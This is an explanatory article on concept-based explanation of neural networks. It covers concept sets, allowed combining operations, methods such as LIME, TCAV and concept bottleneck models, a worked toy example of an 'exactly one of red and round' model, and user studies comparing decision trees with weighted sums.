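# Concept-based explanation: how the choice of human concepts determines what counts as explaining an AI model

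## Explaining a neural network in human concepts

Concept-based explanation describes what a neural network does in terms of properties people already know, such as "striped", "round" or "has a bone spur". It belongs to the wider field of interpretability. The AI Alignment Forum's wiki entry *Interpretability (ML & AI)* defines interpretability as the ability of humans or other outside observers to understand the decision processes and inner workings of AI systems. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, define it as the ability to explain or to present in understandable terms to a human, and they concede that a formal definition of explanation "remains elusive". Concept-based explanation is one attempt at such a definition. Researchers first choose the terms that any explanation may use, then test whether those terms are enough to reproduce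 the network's behaviour.

### Activations, weights and pixels

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. An input such as a photograph enters as a list of numbers, usually three for each pixel. The first layer multiplies these numbers by weights, adds up the products and passes each sum through a simple nonlinear function. The next layer does the same with the results, and so on until the last layer produces an output, such as a score for "zebra". Training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit a collection of examples.

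A layer's activations are the numbers it produces for a given input. After training, the weights stay fixed, while the activations change with every input. A layer with 512 units turns each photograph into a list of 512 activations, so one can treat the layer as a function from inputs to points in a 512-dimensional space.

Anyone who has a copy of the network can print all of these numbers, but the printout is not an explanation, partly because it contains too many numbers to understand. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, point out that even a linear model, which only multiplies each input variable by a weight and adds the results, can have this problem. If hundreds or thousands of variables contribute significantly to a prediction, no user can reasonably be expected to understand why the model made it, even though they can inspect every weight.

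The units are also a difficulty. A saliency map, a common way to shorten the printout, colours each pixel of a picture by how strongly a small change to that pixel would change the output. But Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) observe in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* that people rarely understand images in terms of pixels. People go by strokes, textures and shapes.

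Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, tested whether saliency maps show people which concept a network relies on. They trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written into each picture, and for each network they replaced a different share of the captions with random words. A network could learn to use the object, the caption or both. The researchers then tested the networks on pictures without captions, where high accuracy meant that a network had relied on the object. They showed saliency maps for two of the networks to 50 crowdworkers, who rated how important the object and the caption were to the network. The workers identified the more important concept 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and wrong answers came with high confidence about as often as right ones. The experiment covered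 only two kinds of saliency map and a small artificial dataset, but the question was simple. The workers had to infer "caption" or "object" from coloured pixels on their own. Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022), in *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks*, think this step probably caused the failure, since saliency scores give the importance of raw inputs and the question was about concepts.

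### The proposal

The proposal is to choose the vocabulary before looking for the explanation. Write m for the model and m(x) for its output on an input x. Then choose:

- a concept set C, which is a list of k concepts, each of them a property that an input can have or lack, or have to a degree;
- a concept map g, which assigns to each input x a value for every concept in C, for example 1 for "present" and 0 for "absent";
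- a class F of allowed operations, meaning ways to combine concept values, such as weighted sums or shallow decision trees (short sequences of yes-or-no questions).

An explanation of m is a member f of F, the combining function, that takes the concept values and comes close to the model's output. Closeness needs a tolerance ε and a stated collection of inputs D, and f must stay within a stated size s:

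f(g(x)) differs from m(x) by at most ε for every x in D, and size(f) ≤ s.

In a medical example from Ribeiro and colleagues, a model predicts from a patient's record that the patient has the flu. The explanation is a short weighted list in which "sneeze" and "headache" count towards flu and "no fatigue" counts against it. The symptoms make up C, g extracts them from the record, and f is the weighted list. A doctor can compare the list with what she knows about flu, which she could not do with the model's weights.

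Anyone who applies the definition must still choose the concepts and operations, the collection D, the tolerance, and the measure of size. The concepts and operations form the language of the explanation. D may contain every record a hospital will ever see, or one record and slight variations of it, and a short f is easier to find for the smaller collection. The tolerance can apply to every input, as in the formula above, or only to the average over many inputs, which can hide a bad error on a rare case. Size may mean the number of non-zero weights in a sum, the depth of a tree, or something else that makes the explanation harder to read. What can go into the formula also depends on the user, although the user does not appear in it, because "joint space narrowing" is a concept for a radiologist but may mean nothing to her patient.

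The definition also requires only that the outputs match. Two different computations can agree on every input in D, so a good match does not by itself establish faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation describes the computation the model performs.

### Where the parts come from

The closest formal ancestor is LIME, the method that Ribeiro and colleagues introduced. In the letters used here, LIME explains the model's output on one input x by searching F for the f that minimises

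L(m, f, π_x) + Ω(f),

where L measures how badly f matches m on inputs near x, π_x defines "near", and Ω measures the complexity of f. For a text, the method deletes random words from the original, runs the model on each mutilated version, and fits a weighted sum to the results, with more importance given to versions that resemble the original. A hard cap on the number of words with non-zero weight keeps the sum short. For an image, patches of similar pixels take the place of words. The formula has lasted: *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (2026), a review, still uses it to explain fidelity, the closeness with which an explanation approximates a model's predictions.

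Ribeiro and colleagues noticed early that the method can fail because of its vocabulary. If a model classifies sepia-toned photographs as "retro", no list of present and absent patches explains this behaviour, because the tone of the whole picture is not a patch. Someone has to add the concept "sepia-toned" to C, because without it even a better search through F would not find an explanation.

Doshi-Velez and Kim's paper is the best-known statement of the idea that explanations come in units that depend on the reader. They call these units "cognitive chunks" and ask what form the chunks take (raw input variables, derived notions such as "neurological disorder", or typical examples), how many there are, whether some are built from others, and whether they interact linearly or nonlinearly. These questions correspond roughly to the choice of C, s and F. A reader's experience influences which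 chunks the reader has. For example, a clinician may group autism and ADHD as developmental diseases, while a layperson sees two unrelated words.

Doshi-Velez and Kim offered all this as hypotheses for experiments. They and their colleagues ran some of those experiments in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen et al., 2019). People received explanations of varying complexity and had to predict a system's response, check a suggested response, or judge whether a change to the input would alter the correctness of that response. Newly defined concepts affected people's performance more than repeated mentions of the same variable did, and the pattern held across tasks and domains. A single number for size is therefore too crude, since two explanations of equal length can introduce different numbers of new concepts.

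Later work defines the scheme more precisely but does not settle which concepts to use. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola define a class of "self-explaining" models that multiply each concept value by a weight and add up the products, or combine them in some similarly simple way. The weights may change from input to input, but only slowly. They also require that each concept value be an interpretable representation of the input and that k, the number of concepts, be small, but they leave both conditions to be specified for each application. Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, define a concept as any function from inputs to numbers between 0 and 1. This covers most methods in the field, but it does not require that a person would recognise the property, a point on which other definitions differ. By contrast, *Position*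 (2026), a paper on how to define interpretability, looks for the class of models interpretable "for a given human user". It compares building such models to a recipe, with ingredients and elementary cooking operations.

### "Basis" in a loose sense

Writers often call the concept set a basis. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola speak of "interpretable basis concepts", and Kim and colleagues describe human thought as a space spanned by vectors that stand for concepts, and an interpretation as a function from the machine's space to the human one. The word is helpful if it isn't taken literally. In linear algebra, a basis of a space is a set of vectors such that every vector in the space is a weighted sum of them in exactly one way. A concept set usually doesn't meet this definition, because some vectors in the space aren't weighted sums of the concept vectors, and others are weighted sums of them in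 more than one way.

Human concepts may not account for everything in a layer's activations. *Interpretable Basis Decomposition for Visual Explanation* (2018) splits the activations into components with human labels and measures the residual that the labels do not cover. The labelled components are therefore not a true basis, which would leave no residual. In the version that Yeh and colleagues describe, the method approximates the weights from the layer to a class score as a sum of a few concept vectors, with no negative coefficients.

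A concept set can also allow more than one way to write the same explanation. If C contains both "red" and "not red", then 2 × red − 1 and red − not red always have the same value, although a reader might take them for different explanations. Less extreme overlaps are common. Kim and colleagues report that related concepts, such as brown hair and black hair, often correspond to directions in activation space that are far from perpendicular. The vectors in a mathematical basis need not be perpendicular either, but when concepts overlap, the weight on one can depend on which others are in the set. The comparison with a basis also does not carry over to decision trees, which do not add vectors.

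### Fitting an explanation afterwards or building it in

There are two ways to obtain a concept-based explanation. In the first, called post-hoc explanation, an analyst takes a trained network and looks for g and f. LIME does this using only the network's outputs. Kim and colleagues instead obtain concept values from the network's internal activations. To capture "striped", an analyst collects photographs of striped things and a set of random photographs, runs both through the network, and records the activations at one layer. A linear classifier then learns to separate the two groups of activations. The vector perpendicular to the boundary is the "concept activation vector" for "striped", and the side of the boundary on which a new photograph's activations fall can serve as its concept value. In one test, about dumbbells, 30 pictures per concept were enough.

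Kim and colleagues use the vector to score each concept by the share of a class's images for which a small step in the concept's direction raises the class score. This can show that stripes matter for "zebra", but it does not yet provide an f, a rule for computing the output from the values of all the concepts.

The alternative is to build the network around the concepts from the start. The standard example is the concept bottleneck model, described in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen et al., 2020). Its first part, g, takes the raw input and predicts a value for each of k concepts that people specified beforehand. Its second part, f, computes the output from those k values alone. The whole model is therefore f(g(x)) by construction, so the explanation matches the model exactly and needs no tolerance. However, the values g predicts may not agree with the concepts as people apply them.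 They may also carry information about the answer that is unrelated to the concepts' meaning, which researchers call leakage.

Training requires examples labeled with both concepts and final answers. Koh and colleagues compared three schemes. In the independent scheme, f learns from the true concept labels and g learns separately to predict them. In the sequential scheme, g learns first and f then learns from g's predictions. In the joint scheme, f and g learn together, and a weight λ sets how much concept errors count relative to errors in the final answer.

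They tried the schemes on two tasks. One was to grade the severity of arthritis in 36,369 knee x-rays through ten clinical concepts, such as bone spurs and joint space narrowing. The other was to identify 200 bird species in 11,788 photographs through 112 attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape. On the x-rays, where grades run from 0 to 3, the joint model had a typical error (root mean square) of 0.418, against 0.441 for an ordinary network. On the birds, the ordinary network misidentified 17.5% of the test pictures, the joint model 19.9%, and the other two schemes about 24%. The bottleneck thus reduced accuracy on the birds but not on the x-rays. The x-ray task suited it, though, because radiologists use these same clinical concepts to assign the grade.

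The two-part design also lets a user overwrite a concept value and see how the output changes. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is an artefact of the image, she can set the value to "absent" and get a new grade. When Koh and colleagues supplied the correct values for two of the ten concepts, the error on the x-rays fell from above 0.4 to about 0.3. Such an edit tests how the model uses its concept values, not what causes arthritis.

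Koh and colleagues also tried a post-hoc method, training linear classifiers and regressions to recover the same concepts from an ordinary network's activations. The average error was 0.68 on the x-ray concepts and 9% on the bird attributes, compared with 0.53 and 3% for the bottleneck models. A network trained without concept labels may not represent the concepts in a form that a linear method can recover. These results favor building concepts into the model when users know beforehand which ones they want and can pay for the labels. Post-hoc methods remain the only option for a network that nobody can retrain.

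A model with a bottleneck can still have an f that is hard to read. For the birds, f was a single layer of weighted sums with 22,400 weights, one for each pair of attribute and species. For the x-rays, f was a small neural network with three layers. Someone who allows only weighted sums in F would accept the bird model's f, provided it is not too large, and reject the x-ray model's, even though both models work entirely through human concepts. When Koh and colleagues replaced the three-layer f with a linear one, accuracy stayed about the same, but correcting the concept values helped less, and they could not say why.

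### Four objects and two concepts

The roles of C and F are easier to see in a model small enough to check by hand. Its inputs are four objects: a red ball, a red cube, a blue ball and a blue cube. C contains two concepts, "red" and "round", and the concept map g gives each object a 1 or a 0 for each concept. The model m outputs 1 when an object is red or round but not both, and 0 otherwise.

| Object | Red | Round | Model output m(x) |
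|---|---|---|---|
| Red ball | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Red cube | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Blue ball | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Blue cube | 0 | 0 | 0 |

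## Which operations may combine the concepts

In one sense, the table of the four objects explains the toy model. Anyone who knows whether an object is red and whether it is round can look up the output. Such a table exists whenever the output depends only on the concept values, but with k yes-or-no concepts it has 2^k rows. Ten concepts need 1,024 rows, and the 112 bird attributes that Koh and colleagues used would need about 5 × 10^33. If F contained every function of the concept values, a table of that length would count as an explanation. Researchers therefore restrict F, usually to weighted sums, decision trees and short lists of if-then rules, because they think people can read these.

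### Simulatability

The usual test of readability is simulatability, which means that a person can work through a model's steps and predict its output. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) connects simulatability with the strictest sense of transparency, in which a person can contemplate the entire model at once.

There is no standard way to measure how well a person can simulate a model. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) used a survey that asked people to pick a formula's output from several answers, and scored the formula by the share of correct picks. *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018) sets a limit in advance: a person of normal cognition can simulate a linear regression with at most two variables, or a decision tree of depth two with four leaves (the end points where the tree gives its output).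 The limit looks too strict for linear regression. A linear version of the x-ray grader adds up ten products, which a radiologist with a pencil could do in a few minutes. But limits are still used, and the benchmark *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) caps the depth of its standard decision trees to keep them simulatable.

Lipton also notes that simulatability can depend on the total size of the model and on the work needed for one prediction. A balanced tree with 1,024 leaves contains 1,023 questions, but each prediction requires answering only ten of them. What counts as a reasonable amount of either is subjective, and Lipton concludes that no linear model, rule system or tree is intrinsically interpretable. A deep tree, or a sum over very many variables, may be less transparent than a compact neural network. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2020) agrees about deep trees and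 linear models with hundreds of features. As remedies, it mentions LASSO, which sets many of the weights in a sum to zero, and pruning, which shortens trees.

*Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) calls it a convention to see decision trees and linear regression as transparent and deep learning as opaque. There may still be good reasons for this convention.

### Why sums and trees are readable in different ways

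In *ML interpretability*, Räz (2024) looks for those reasons. He asks how well a person understands the whole function a model computes, and sets aside whether the function is true of the world. He doesn't consider a feeling of understanding enough, so he looks for abilities that others can check, such as changing an input and inferring the new output, or anticipating how the function behaves without calculating.

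A reader can interpret a weighted sum one variable at a time because each weight gives one variable's contribution and the contributions add up without affecting one another. The same change in an input also has the same effect everywhere, which is true only of linear functions. If a reader learns from one picture that adding "striped" raises the score by 3, they know it does so in every picture.

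A decision tree gives no such guarantee. It divides the inputs into regions and assigns a constant output to each, so knowing the output in one region doesn't help a reader predict the output in another. Trees are readable instead because a short path of questions describes each region. The reader starts with the whole division and works down to the outputs. Size is also a more serious problem for trees, because a tree that grows without limit can fit any finite set of data perfectly. Räz therefore counts only small trees as interpretable. He prefers not to define "small" and says instead that interpretability declines as the tree grows.

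He concludes that sums and trees belong to two paradigms of interpretability, and finds that, for the continuous inputs he considers, the only functions in both families are constants. With yes-or-no concepts the overlap is a little larger, since a tree whose only question is "Is it red?" gives the same outputs as a constant plus one weighted term.

Räz lists four things that affect readability: the number of inputs, the size of the model, how nonlinear the effect of a single input may be, and how complicated the interactions between inputs are. These do not combine into one score. For example, MARS is a regression method that combines features of sums and trees, and its final model is selected partly for simplicity, measured by counting extra variables and extra splits. Räz finds no theoretical justification for any particular balance between the two, so the user makes a pragmatic choice.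 He nevertheless denies that interpretability is ill-defined, pointing out that mathematicians prove different theorems by different methods and can still check whether each proof is acceptable.

### Exactly one of red and round

The toy model shows that the choice between sums and trees can decide whether an explanation exists at all. Suppose F contains only weighted sums with a threshold. Give "red" the weight a and "round" the weight b, and let the output be 1 when the sum reaches a threshold t and 0 when it stays below. To match the model, the numbers must satisfy one inequality for each object:

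- red ball, output 0: a + b < t
- red cube, output 1: a ≥ t
- blue ball, output 1: b ≥ t
- blue cube, output 0: 0 < t

Adding the two middle lines gives a + b ≥ 2t. The last line requires t to be positive, so 2t is greater than t, and so is a + b. But the first line requires a + b to be less than t. No choice of a, b and t satisfies all four lines, so F contains no exact explanation of the model.

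Allowing more error hides the failure but does not fix it. The rule "red or round" is a weighted sum with a threshold, and it gets three of the four objects right. An ordinary linear regression, which has no threshold, fits best as the constant 0.5, with zero weight on both concepts. A reader would conclude that neither colour nor shape matters, although changing either one always changes the output.

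A decision tree of depth two has no difficulty:

```
Is it red?
├── yes → Is it round?
│         ├── yes → 0
│         └── no  → 1
└── no  → Is it round?
          ├── yes → 1
          └── no  → 0
```

The tree works because the answer to the first question can change how the second answer affects the result, whereas in a sum, being round always adds the same amount.

One can also keep the sums and add concepts to C. With a third concept, "red and round", the expression red + round − 2 × (red and round) gives the right output for every object. If C includes "exactly one of red and round", a single term is enough. Adding concepts can therefore replace adding operations, and a formula may be short only because one of its concepts is complicated.

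Three methods for real networks deal with interactions of this kind in different ways.

### Splitting a class score into concepts

In a typical image classifier, the last step is already a weighted sum. The network multiplies the activations a of its second-to-last layer by a weight vector w, one for each class, and adds a constant to get the class score. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) built Interpretable Basis Decomposition on this step. Each concept gets a vector u, which, as Yeh and colleagues note, comes from the same recipe as a concept activation vector, except that it always belongs to this layer. The method then writes the class's weight vector as

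w = α₁u₁ + … + αₙuₙ + r,

where the α's are numbers and r is the residual, the part that the chosen concepts leave over. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) spells out the consequence. Because the score is linear in the activations, multiplying both sides by a splits the score in the same way:

w·a = α₁(u₁·a) + … + αₙ(uₙ·a) + r·a.

Each product uᵢ·a is a concept value, and αᵢ is its weight. If a picture scores 10 for "bedroom", the split might assign 5 to "bed", 2 to "pillow" and 3 to the residual.

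The equation holds for any set of concepts, since one can set every α to zero and let r equal w. A small residual share is therefore the evidence that the concepts explain the model. The toy model shows what the residual can contain. Suppose the second-to-last layer has three units, one for "red", one for "round" and one that is active only when both are present, with weights 1, 1 and −2. If C contains only "red" and "round", each concept gets a coefficient of 1 and the residual is the third unit. The residual contributes −2 for the red ball and nothing for the other three objects, so the named concepts leave out the interaction.

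A weighted sum suits this layer because the network also adds here. The concept values already include the results of the earlier layers' nonlinear computation, which the sum does not explain. *Interpretable Basis Decomposition for Visual Explanation* reports that in an evaluation with crowdworkers, the method gave more faithful and interpretable explanations than other recent methods. The evaluation compared complete visual explanations, so it does not show how much the sum contributed.

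How easy a sum is to read also depends on the kind of values it adds. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *UFO*, a framework that covers several such methods, observe that most of them use linear functions because people find a linear combination easy to understand. They add that "a bed is present" is easier to reason with than "the probability of a bed is 0.74". To measure how simpler values affect accuracy, they explained a scene classifier with linear functions of 16 concepts and compared the explanation's output scores with the model's. For the version that only distinguishes indoor from outdoor scenes, the average distance was 0.93 when concept values could be any number and 4.20 when they were yes-or-no labels. Probabilities, which should fall between the two, did worst at 6.79, so the error did not rise steadily as the values became simpler. The yes-or-no values were also human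 annotations, while the others came from the network's activations, so the gap is not due to rounding alone.

### Weights that change with the input

In the letters used here, a self-explaining model of the kind that Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola define computes

m(x) = θ₁(x)g₁(x) + … + θₖ(x)gₖ(x),

where gᵢ(x) is the value of concept i and θᵢ(x) is its weight for this particular input. The explanation of one output is the list of k pairs, each with a concept value and a weight. A neural network can supply the weights, which makes the class of models very flexible. Without a further restriction, as they say themselves, such a model would be no more interpretable than any other deep network, because the weights could jump arbitrarily from one picture to the next.

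Their restriction is a stability condition. Around each input, the weights may change by at most some constant L times the change in the concept values. During training they encourage this by penalizing the difference between how the output responds to small changes in the input and how it would respond if the weights were fixed. A number λ sets how much the penalty counts against accuracy. The resulting model behaves like a linear model near any given input but not across all inputs.

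Such a model can compute the toy function. Let the weight of "red" be 1 − round and the weight of "round" be 1 − red. For the red cube, "red" has value 1 and weight 1, which gives the output 1. For the red ball both weights are 0, and so is the output. These weights meet the stability condition with L = 1, because they change exactly as much as the concept values do. (The training penalty would still count against them if "red" and "round" could take values in between, since the weights would then differ from the output's real slopes.)

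The red cube's explanation, "red counts 1", doesn't show the reader that red would count for nothing if the object were round. That interaction is in the rule that produces the weights, and in a self-explaining network the rule is itself a neural network. Normally, what a reader learns from a weighted sum about one input applies to all the others, which is one of the properties that make it interpretable in Räz's account. Here it applies only to nearby inputs.

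Another difference from the scheme f(g(x)) is that the weights depend on x itself, so the concept values alone need not determine the output. The stability condition prevents neighbouring inputs with equal concept values from getting different weights, but it applies only locally. Two pictures that lie far apart may have the same value for every concept and still receive different weights and outputs, and the concept values would not explain the difference.

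### Minimal sets of concepts

In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) explain the network's answer on an image by sets of concepts, rather than by sums or trees. They test a set by erasing concepts, that is, altering the activations until the concepts' strength is zero. An abductive explanation is a minimal sufficient set: as long as its concepts remain, erasing any combination of the others leaves the answer unchanged. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set whose erasure changes the answer. "Minimal" means that no smaller part of the set would do. For one picture of a ship, keeping "harbour" was sufficient, while another explanation for ships was a pair of concepts whose joint erasure changed the answer.

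In the toy model, the output for the red ball is 0. If erasing a concept means setting it to 0, erasing either "red" or "round" alone changes the output to 1, so each is a contrastive explanation by itself. The only sufficient set contains both concepts, because if only one is held fixed, erasing the other changes the output. These sets show the interaction that the fitted sum did not capture.

The search is difficult because each of the n concepts can be in or out, which gives 2^n possible sets. Confirming that a set of s concepts is sufficient also requires trying every combination of erasures among the remaining n − s, which takes 2^(n−s) runs of the network's final part. The experiments used 150 to 300 concepts, and even 150 give about 1.4 × 10^45 possible sets.

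Canizales and colleagues shorten the check by assuming monotonicity, meaning that restoring an erased concept never moves the network's output away from its original answer. Under this assumption, one run is enough, because a set is sufficient if the answer stays the same when everything outside the set is erased. They report evidence for the assumption in the networks they studied, but the toy model violates it. When both concepts are erased from the red ball, the output is still 0, so the shortcut accepts the empty set as sufficient, which suggests that no concept matters. Yet restoring "red" alone changes the output to 1.

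Even though the check takes little compute, n concepts still form 2^n sets. One algorithm therefore considers only sets of at most two concepts, which for 300 concepts leaves 45,150 non-empty sets. Another runs for at most 250 iterations, and every run has a limit of ten hours. The searches still found many explanations. For correctly classified cars, one combination of search and erasure method returned an average of about 548 sufficient sets per image, and for lakes that a network mistook for pasture, the average exceeded 10,000. But in each of the four cases reported in the main results, five or fewer explanations covered all the images under at least one erasure method, and sets of one or two concepts tended to cover more images than larger sets.

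Each set is easy to read, but it shows only which concepts were enough for the output on a given image, or which would have made a difference. Unlike a sum or a tree, it does not supply an f that gives the output for every combination of concept values.

### A user study of trees and sums

Few researchers have asked which form people read better. Mutahar and Miller (2022) did so in *Concept-based Explanations using Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors and Decision Tree*, using a network that recognises bird species. An existing method, ICE, extracts concepts from the network's activations without labels, shows each one through example images, and combines them in a weighted sum. Mutahar and Miller replaced the sum with a decision tree and kept the extraction unchanged.

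They recruited crowdworkers through Amazon Mechanical Turk and assigned each to one of the two forms. Removing incomplete and very fast responses from the original 102 left 70 people, 35 in each group. Each person worked through three training examples and then six test pictures. For every picture, they saw an explanation that covered four species and used 15 concepts, and predicted which species the network would choose. The correct answer was the network's choice, even when it misidentified the bird, so the task comes close to a direct test of simulatability.

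| | Weighted sum | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions by participants | 62.8% | 74.7% |
| Mean confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.3 | 3.9 |
| Agreement of the explanation with the network | 88.9% | 78.7% |

The difference in correct predictions was statistically significant in a one-sided test (p = 0.02), and a two-sided test would roughly double that value. The difference in confidence was clearer (p = 0.0001). Both groups took about the same time. People with the tree were significantly more satisfied and more inclined to call the explanation detailed enough, but the groups did not differ significantly in reported understanding, completeness or trust.

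The tree matched the network about ten percentage points less often than the sum did, even though people predicted the network better with the tree. The agreement figures come from a separate computation, averaged over different numbers of species and concepts. The choice between the two operations therefore depends on the criterion, with human prediction favoring the tree and fidelity favoring the sum.

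The study is small, covering one network, one set of bird pictures and tasks with only four species. Mutahar and Miller also displayed the tree as a single picture, while users of the sum had to go through each species' concepts separately and compare them. Some of the tree's advantage may come from this difference in layout rather than from the operations, and a better display of the sum might reduce it. The result supports small trees as a readable form, at least for this task, but does not show that trees in general are easier to read than sums.

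### A thousand leaves and five hundred terms

A list of allowed operations that includes decision trees and weighted sums also allows a tree with a thousand leaves and a sum of five hundred terms. Nobody can hold either in mind at once, so both fail Lipton's strictest test. When the tests are more specific tasks, the tree and the sum fail on different ones.

The tree contains 999 questions. If it is balanced, a reader reaches any output after about ten of them, though a badly lopsided tree could require hundreds. But to learn how "red" affects the output, the reader has to inspect every place where the question "Is it red?" occurs. There may be dozens, and being red may raise the output at some and lower it at others.

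With the sum, a reader can answer the same question in a moment, because the weight on "red" gives its effect for every input, whatever the values of the other 499 concepts. Predicting an output takes longer. It can require five hundred multiplications, which would take a person about forty minutes at five seconds each. But if the concepts are yes-or-no and a typical picture contains twelve of them, the reader only has to add twelve numbers.

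A list that only names families of functions therefore has no justification beyond convention. One can justify the narrower claim that certain readers can perform a certain task with a given form up to a given size. Experiments like Mutahar and Miller's can test this claim and could also find the size at which performance collapses. But people have to agree on how many mistakes are acceptable, how long a reader should have to take, and whether twelve more correct predictions in a hundred are worth ten points of fidelity, because experiments cannot settle these questions. A user may also want operations that resemble their own reasoning. A clerk who checks single decisions could reasonably accept the thousand-leaf tree, while an auditor who wants to know what one concept contributes would do better with the sum.

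## What counts as a concept

In the toy model, we took for granted that "red" and "round" were concepts. For real networks, we have to decide what can go into the concept set C. Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues (2024) find in *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision* that definitions of "concept" vary across the literature. The most common definition is a notion that people can describe in natural language, such as "ear", "fluffy" or "fluffy ear". This is too loose to compute with, so researchers also use at least five other definitions that are more exact.

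Four cases help to compare definitions of a concept. "Striped" is the standard example, and any reasonable definition should include it. "Zebra" is just as familiar, but it is also the answer that many image classifiers are supposed to give. "Striped or photographed on a Tuesday" is clearly defined, but nobody has a use for it. The fourth is a texture with no name, which a person would recognise in a new picture but could not describe. Such textures matter in fields such as medicine. *Self-eXplainable AI for Medical Image Analysis* (2024), a survey, separates textual concepts, such as "opacity" and "effusion" for pneumonia, from visual concepts, which are meaningful image features that may have no description in words.

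### A set of labelled examples

The simplest definition is that a concept is whatever a set of labelled examples shows. In Crabbé and van der Schaar's *Concept Activation Regions* (2022), the user supplies positive examples, which contain the concept, and negative examples, which don't. Kim and colleagues also define concepts by examples, and they point out that this lets users ask about properties that are absent from the network's labels and training data.

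Examples can define even a texture with no name, because one can collect pictures of it without describing it. But a finite set of labels fits many properties. If "striped" is defined by thirty striped photographs and thirty plain ones, and none of the plain ones was taken on a Tuesday, the labels fit "striped or photographed on a Tuesday" equally well. For photographs spread evenly over the week, the probability of this is (6/7)^30, or about 1%. With only ten plain photographs, it is about 21%. More examples would rule out the Tuesday property, but the striped photographs may share some other property that the plain ones lack. If every striped photograph shows an animal and no plain one does, the labels cannot distinguish "striped" from "animal".

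Kim and colleagues learned a concept from pictures labelled "CEO" and then sorted photographs of stripes by their similarity to it. The three most similar photographs all showed pinstripes, possibly because of the suits and ties in the CEO pictures. Readers of an explanation have to guess which property the person who chose the examples had in mind.

### A direction in activation space

The concept activation vector of Kim and colleagues assigns a value to a new picture, which a labelled set does not. A picture x produces activations a(x) at the chosen layer. The linear classifier learns a vector w and a number b such that w·a(x) + b is positive for the concept's examples and negative for the random pictures. The concept vector v is w scaled to length 1.

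The full method is called TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), and it computes its score in three steps:

1. Choose a class, such as "zebra", and let h be the rest of the network, which turns the layer's activations into the score for that class.
2. For each picture of the class, compute the sensitivity S(x), the rate at which the score changes when the activations move a small step along v: S(x) = ∇h(a(x))·v.
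3. The TCAV score is the share of the class's pictures for which S(x) is positive.

Suppose a layer has two units and v = (0.6, 0.8). A zebra picture with gradient ∇h = (2, −1) has a sensitivity of 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, and one with gradient (−1, 0.5) has a sensitivity of −0.6 + 0.4 = −0.2. If the sensitivity is positive for 80 out of 100 zebra pictures, the TCAV score is 0.8. The score depends only on the sign of each sensitivity, so a class whose output barely responds to stripes can have the same TCAV score as one whose output responds strongly.

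The procedure produces a vector from any set of pictures. In m dimensions, a flat boundary can separate up to m + 1 points however they are labelled, unless the points line up in some special way. Sixty pictures in a layer of 512 units are therefore almost always separable, even with random labels. To guard against this, Kim and colleagues repeat the fit, typically 500 times, with different random pictures, and keep the concept only if its average score differs significantly from 0.5. For zebras, this test removed a "dotted" vector that had scored highly in one layer. Among the vectors that passed, "striped" was consistently the most important.

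They also tested the method on the networks trained with captions written into the pictures, where they knew roughly what the answer should be. TCAV scores closely followed how much each network relied on the object instead of the caption, which people had been unable to tell from saliency maps. In a medical test, they applied TCAV to a network that grades diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4. For grade 4, the concepts doctors use scored high. For grade 1, a type of aneurysm that indicates a more severe grade also scored fairly high, and the network often mistook grade 1 for grade 2. A doctor who saw the result said she would like to tell the model to give this sign less weight at grade 1.

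Crabbé and van der Schaar object that a network may distinguish striped from plain things without having a direction for "striped". For example, a network that classifies tigers, zebras, lions and cows might place their activations at the four corners of a square, with tigers opposite zebras and lions opposite cows. A straight line can separate any one corner from the other three, so the network can tell the classes apart. But no straight line has tigers and zebras on one side and lions and cows on the other, because the centre of the square lies halfway between each pair and would have to be on both sides. The toy model's "exactly one of red and round" has the same arrangement.

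Their remedy is to define a concept as a region of activation space. A point belongs to the region if its average closeness to the positive examples exceeds its average closeness to the negative ones. (In practice they fit a nonlinear classifier, which takes less computation to evaluate.) A class's new score is the share of its pictures that fall inside the region. This restores "striped" in the example of the square, but the new score measures something different from TCAV's, since a picture can lie in the striped region even if stripes make no difference to its class score. Lee and colleagues also mention that a nonlinear link between activations and concept is harder to interpret.

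Defining a concept as a direction usually excludes "striped or photographed on a Tuesday", because pixels rarely reveal the date. A classifier trained on such examples should fail on new Tuesday photographs without stripes, and Kim and colleagues do measure accuracy on held-out examples. The significance test alone might miss the problem. If half of the positive examples are striped, the vector will probably lean towards stripes each time it is fitted and get a stable, high score for zebras. The test shows that the vector is stably related to the class, but a person still has to check that the vector matches its label, for instance by looking at the pictures it ranks highest.

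A network can have a direction for a texture with no name, just as it can for "striped", provided it responds to that texture. It can also have one for "zebra", since the last layer of a typical classifier has a weight vector for each class. But every other direction in the space also qualifies as a concept, and most probably correspond to nothing a person would recognise. The choice of layer also matters. Kim and colleagues found that classifiers for colours were accurate throughout the network, while those for people and objects became more accurate in later layers.

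### A function from inputs to numbers

Kůr and colleagues define a concept more broadly, as any function from inputs to numbers between 0 and 1. Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, use the same kind of function but treat the number as a probability, so a g(x) of 0.9 for "red" means the object is red with probability 0.9. For Kůr and colleagues, the number can instead express a degree. The difference affects how a user should understand an explanation. A value of 0.5 for "striped" could describe a shirt with faint stripes in a sharp photograph, or a blurred photograph of a shirt that has either bold stripes or none, and a weighted sum treats the two the same.

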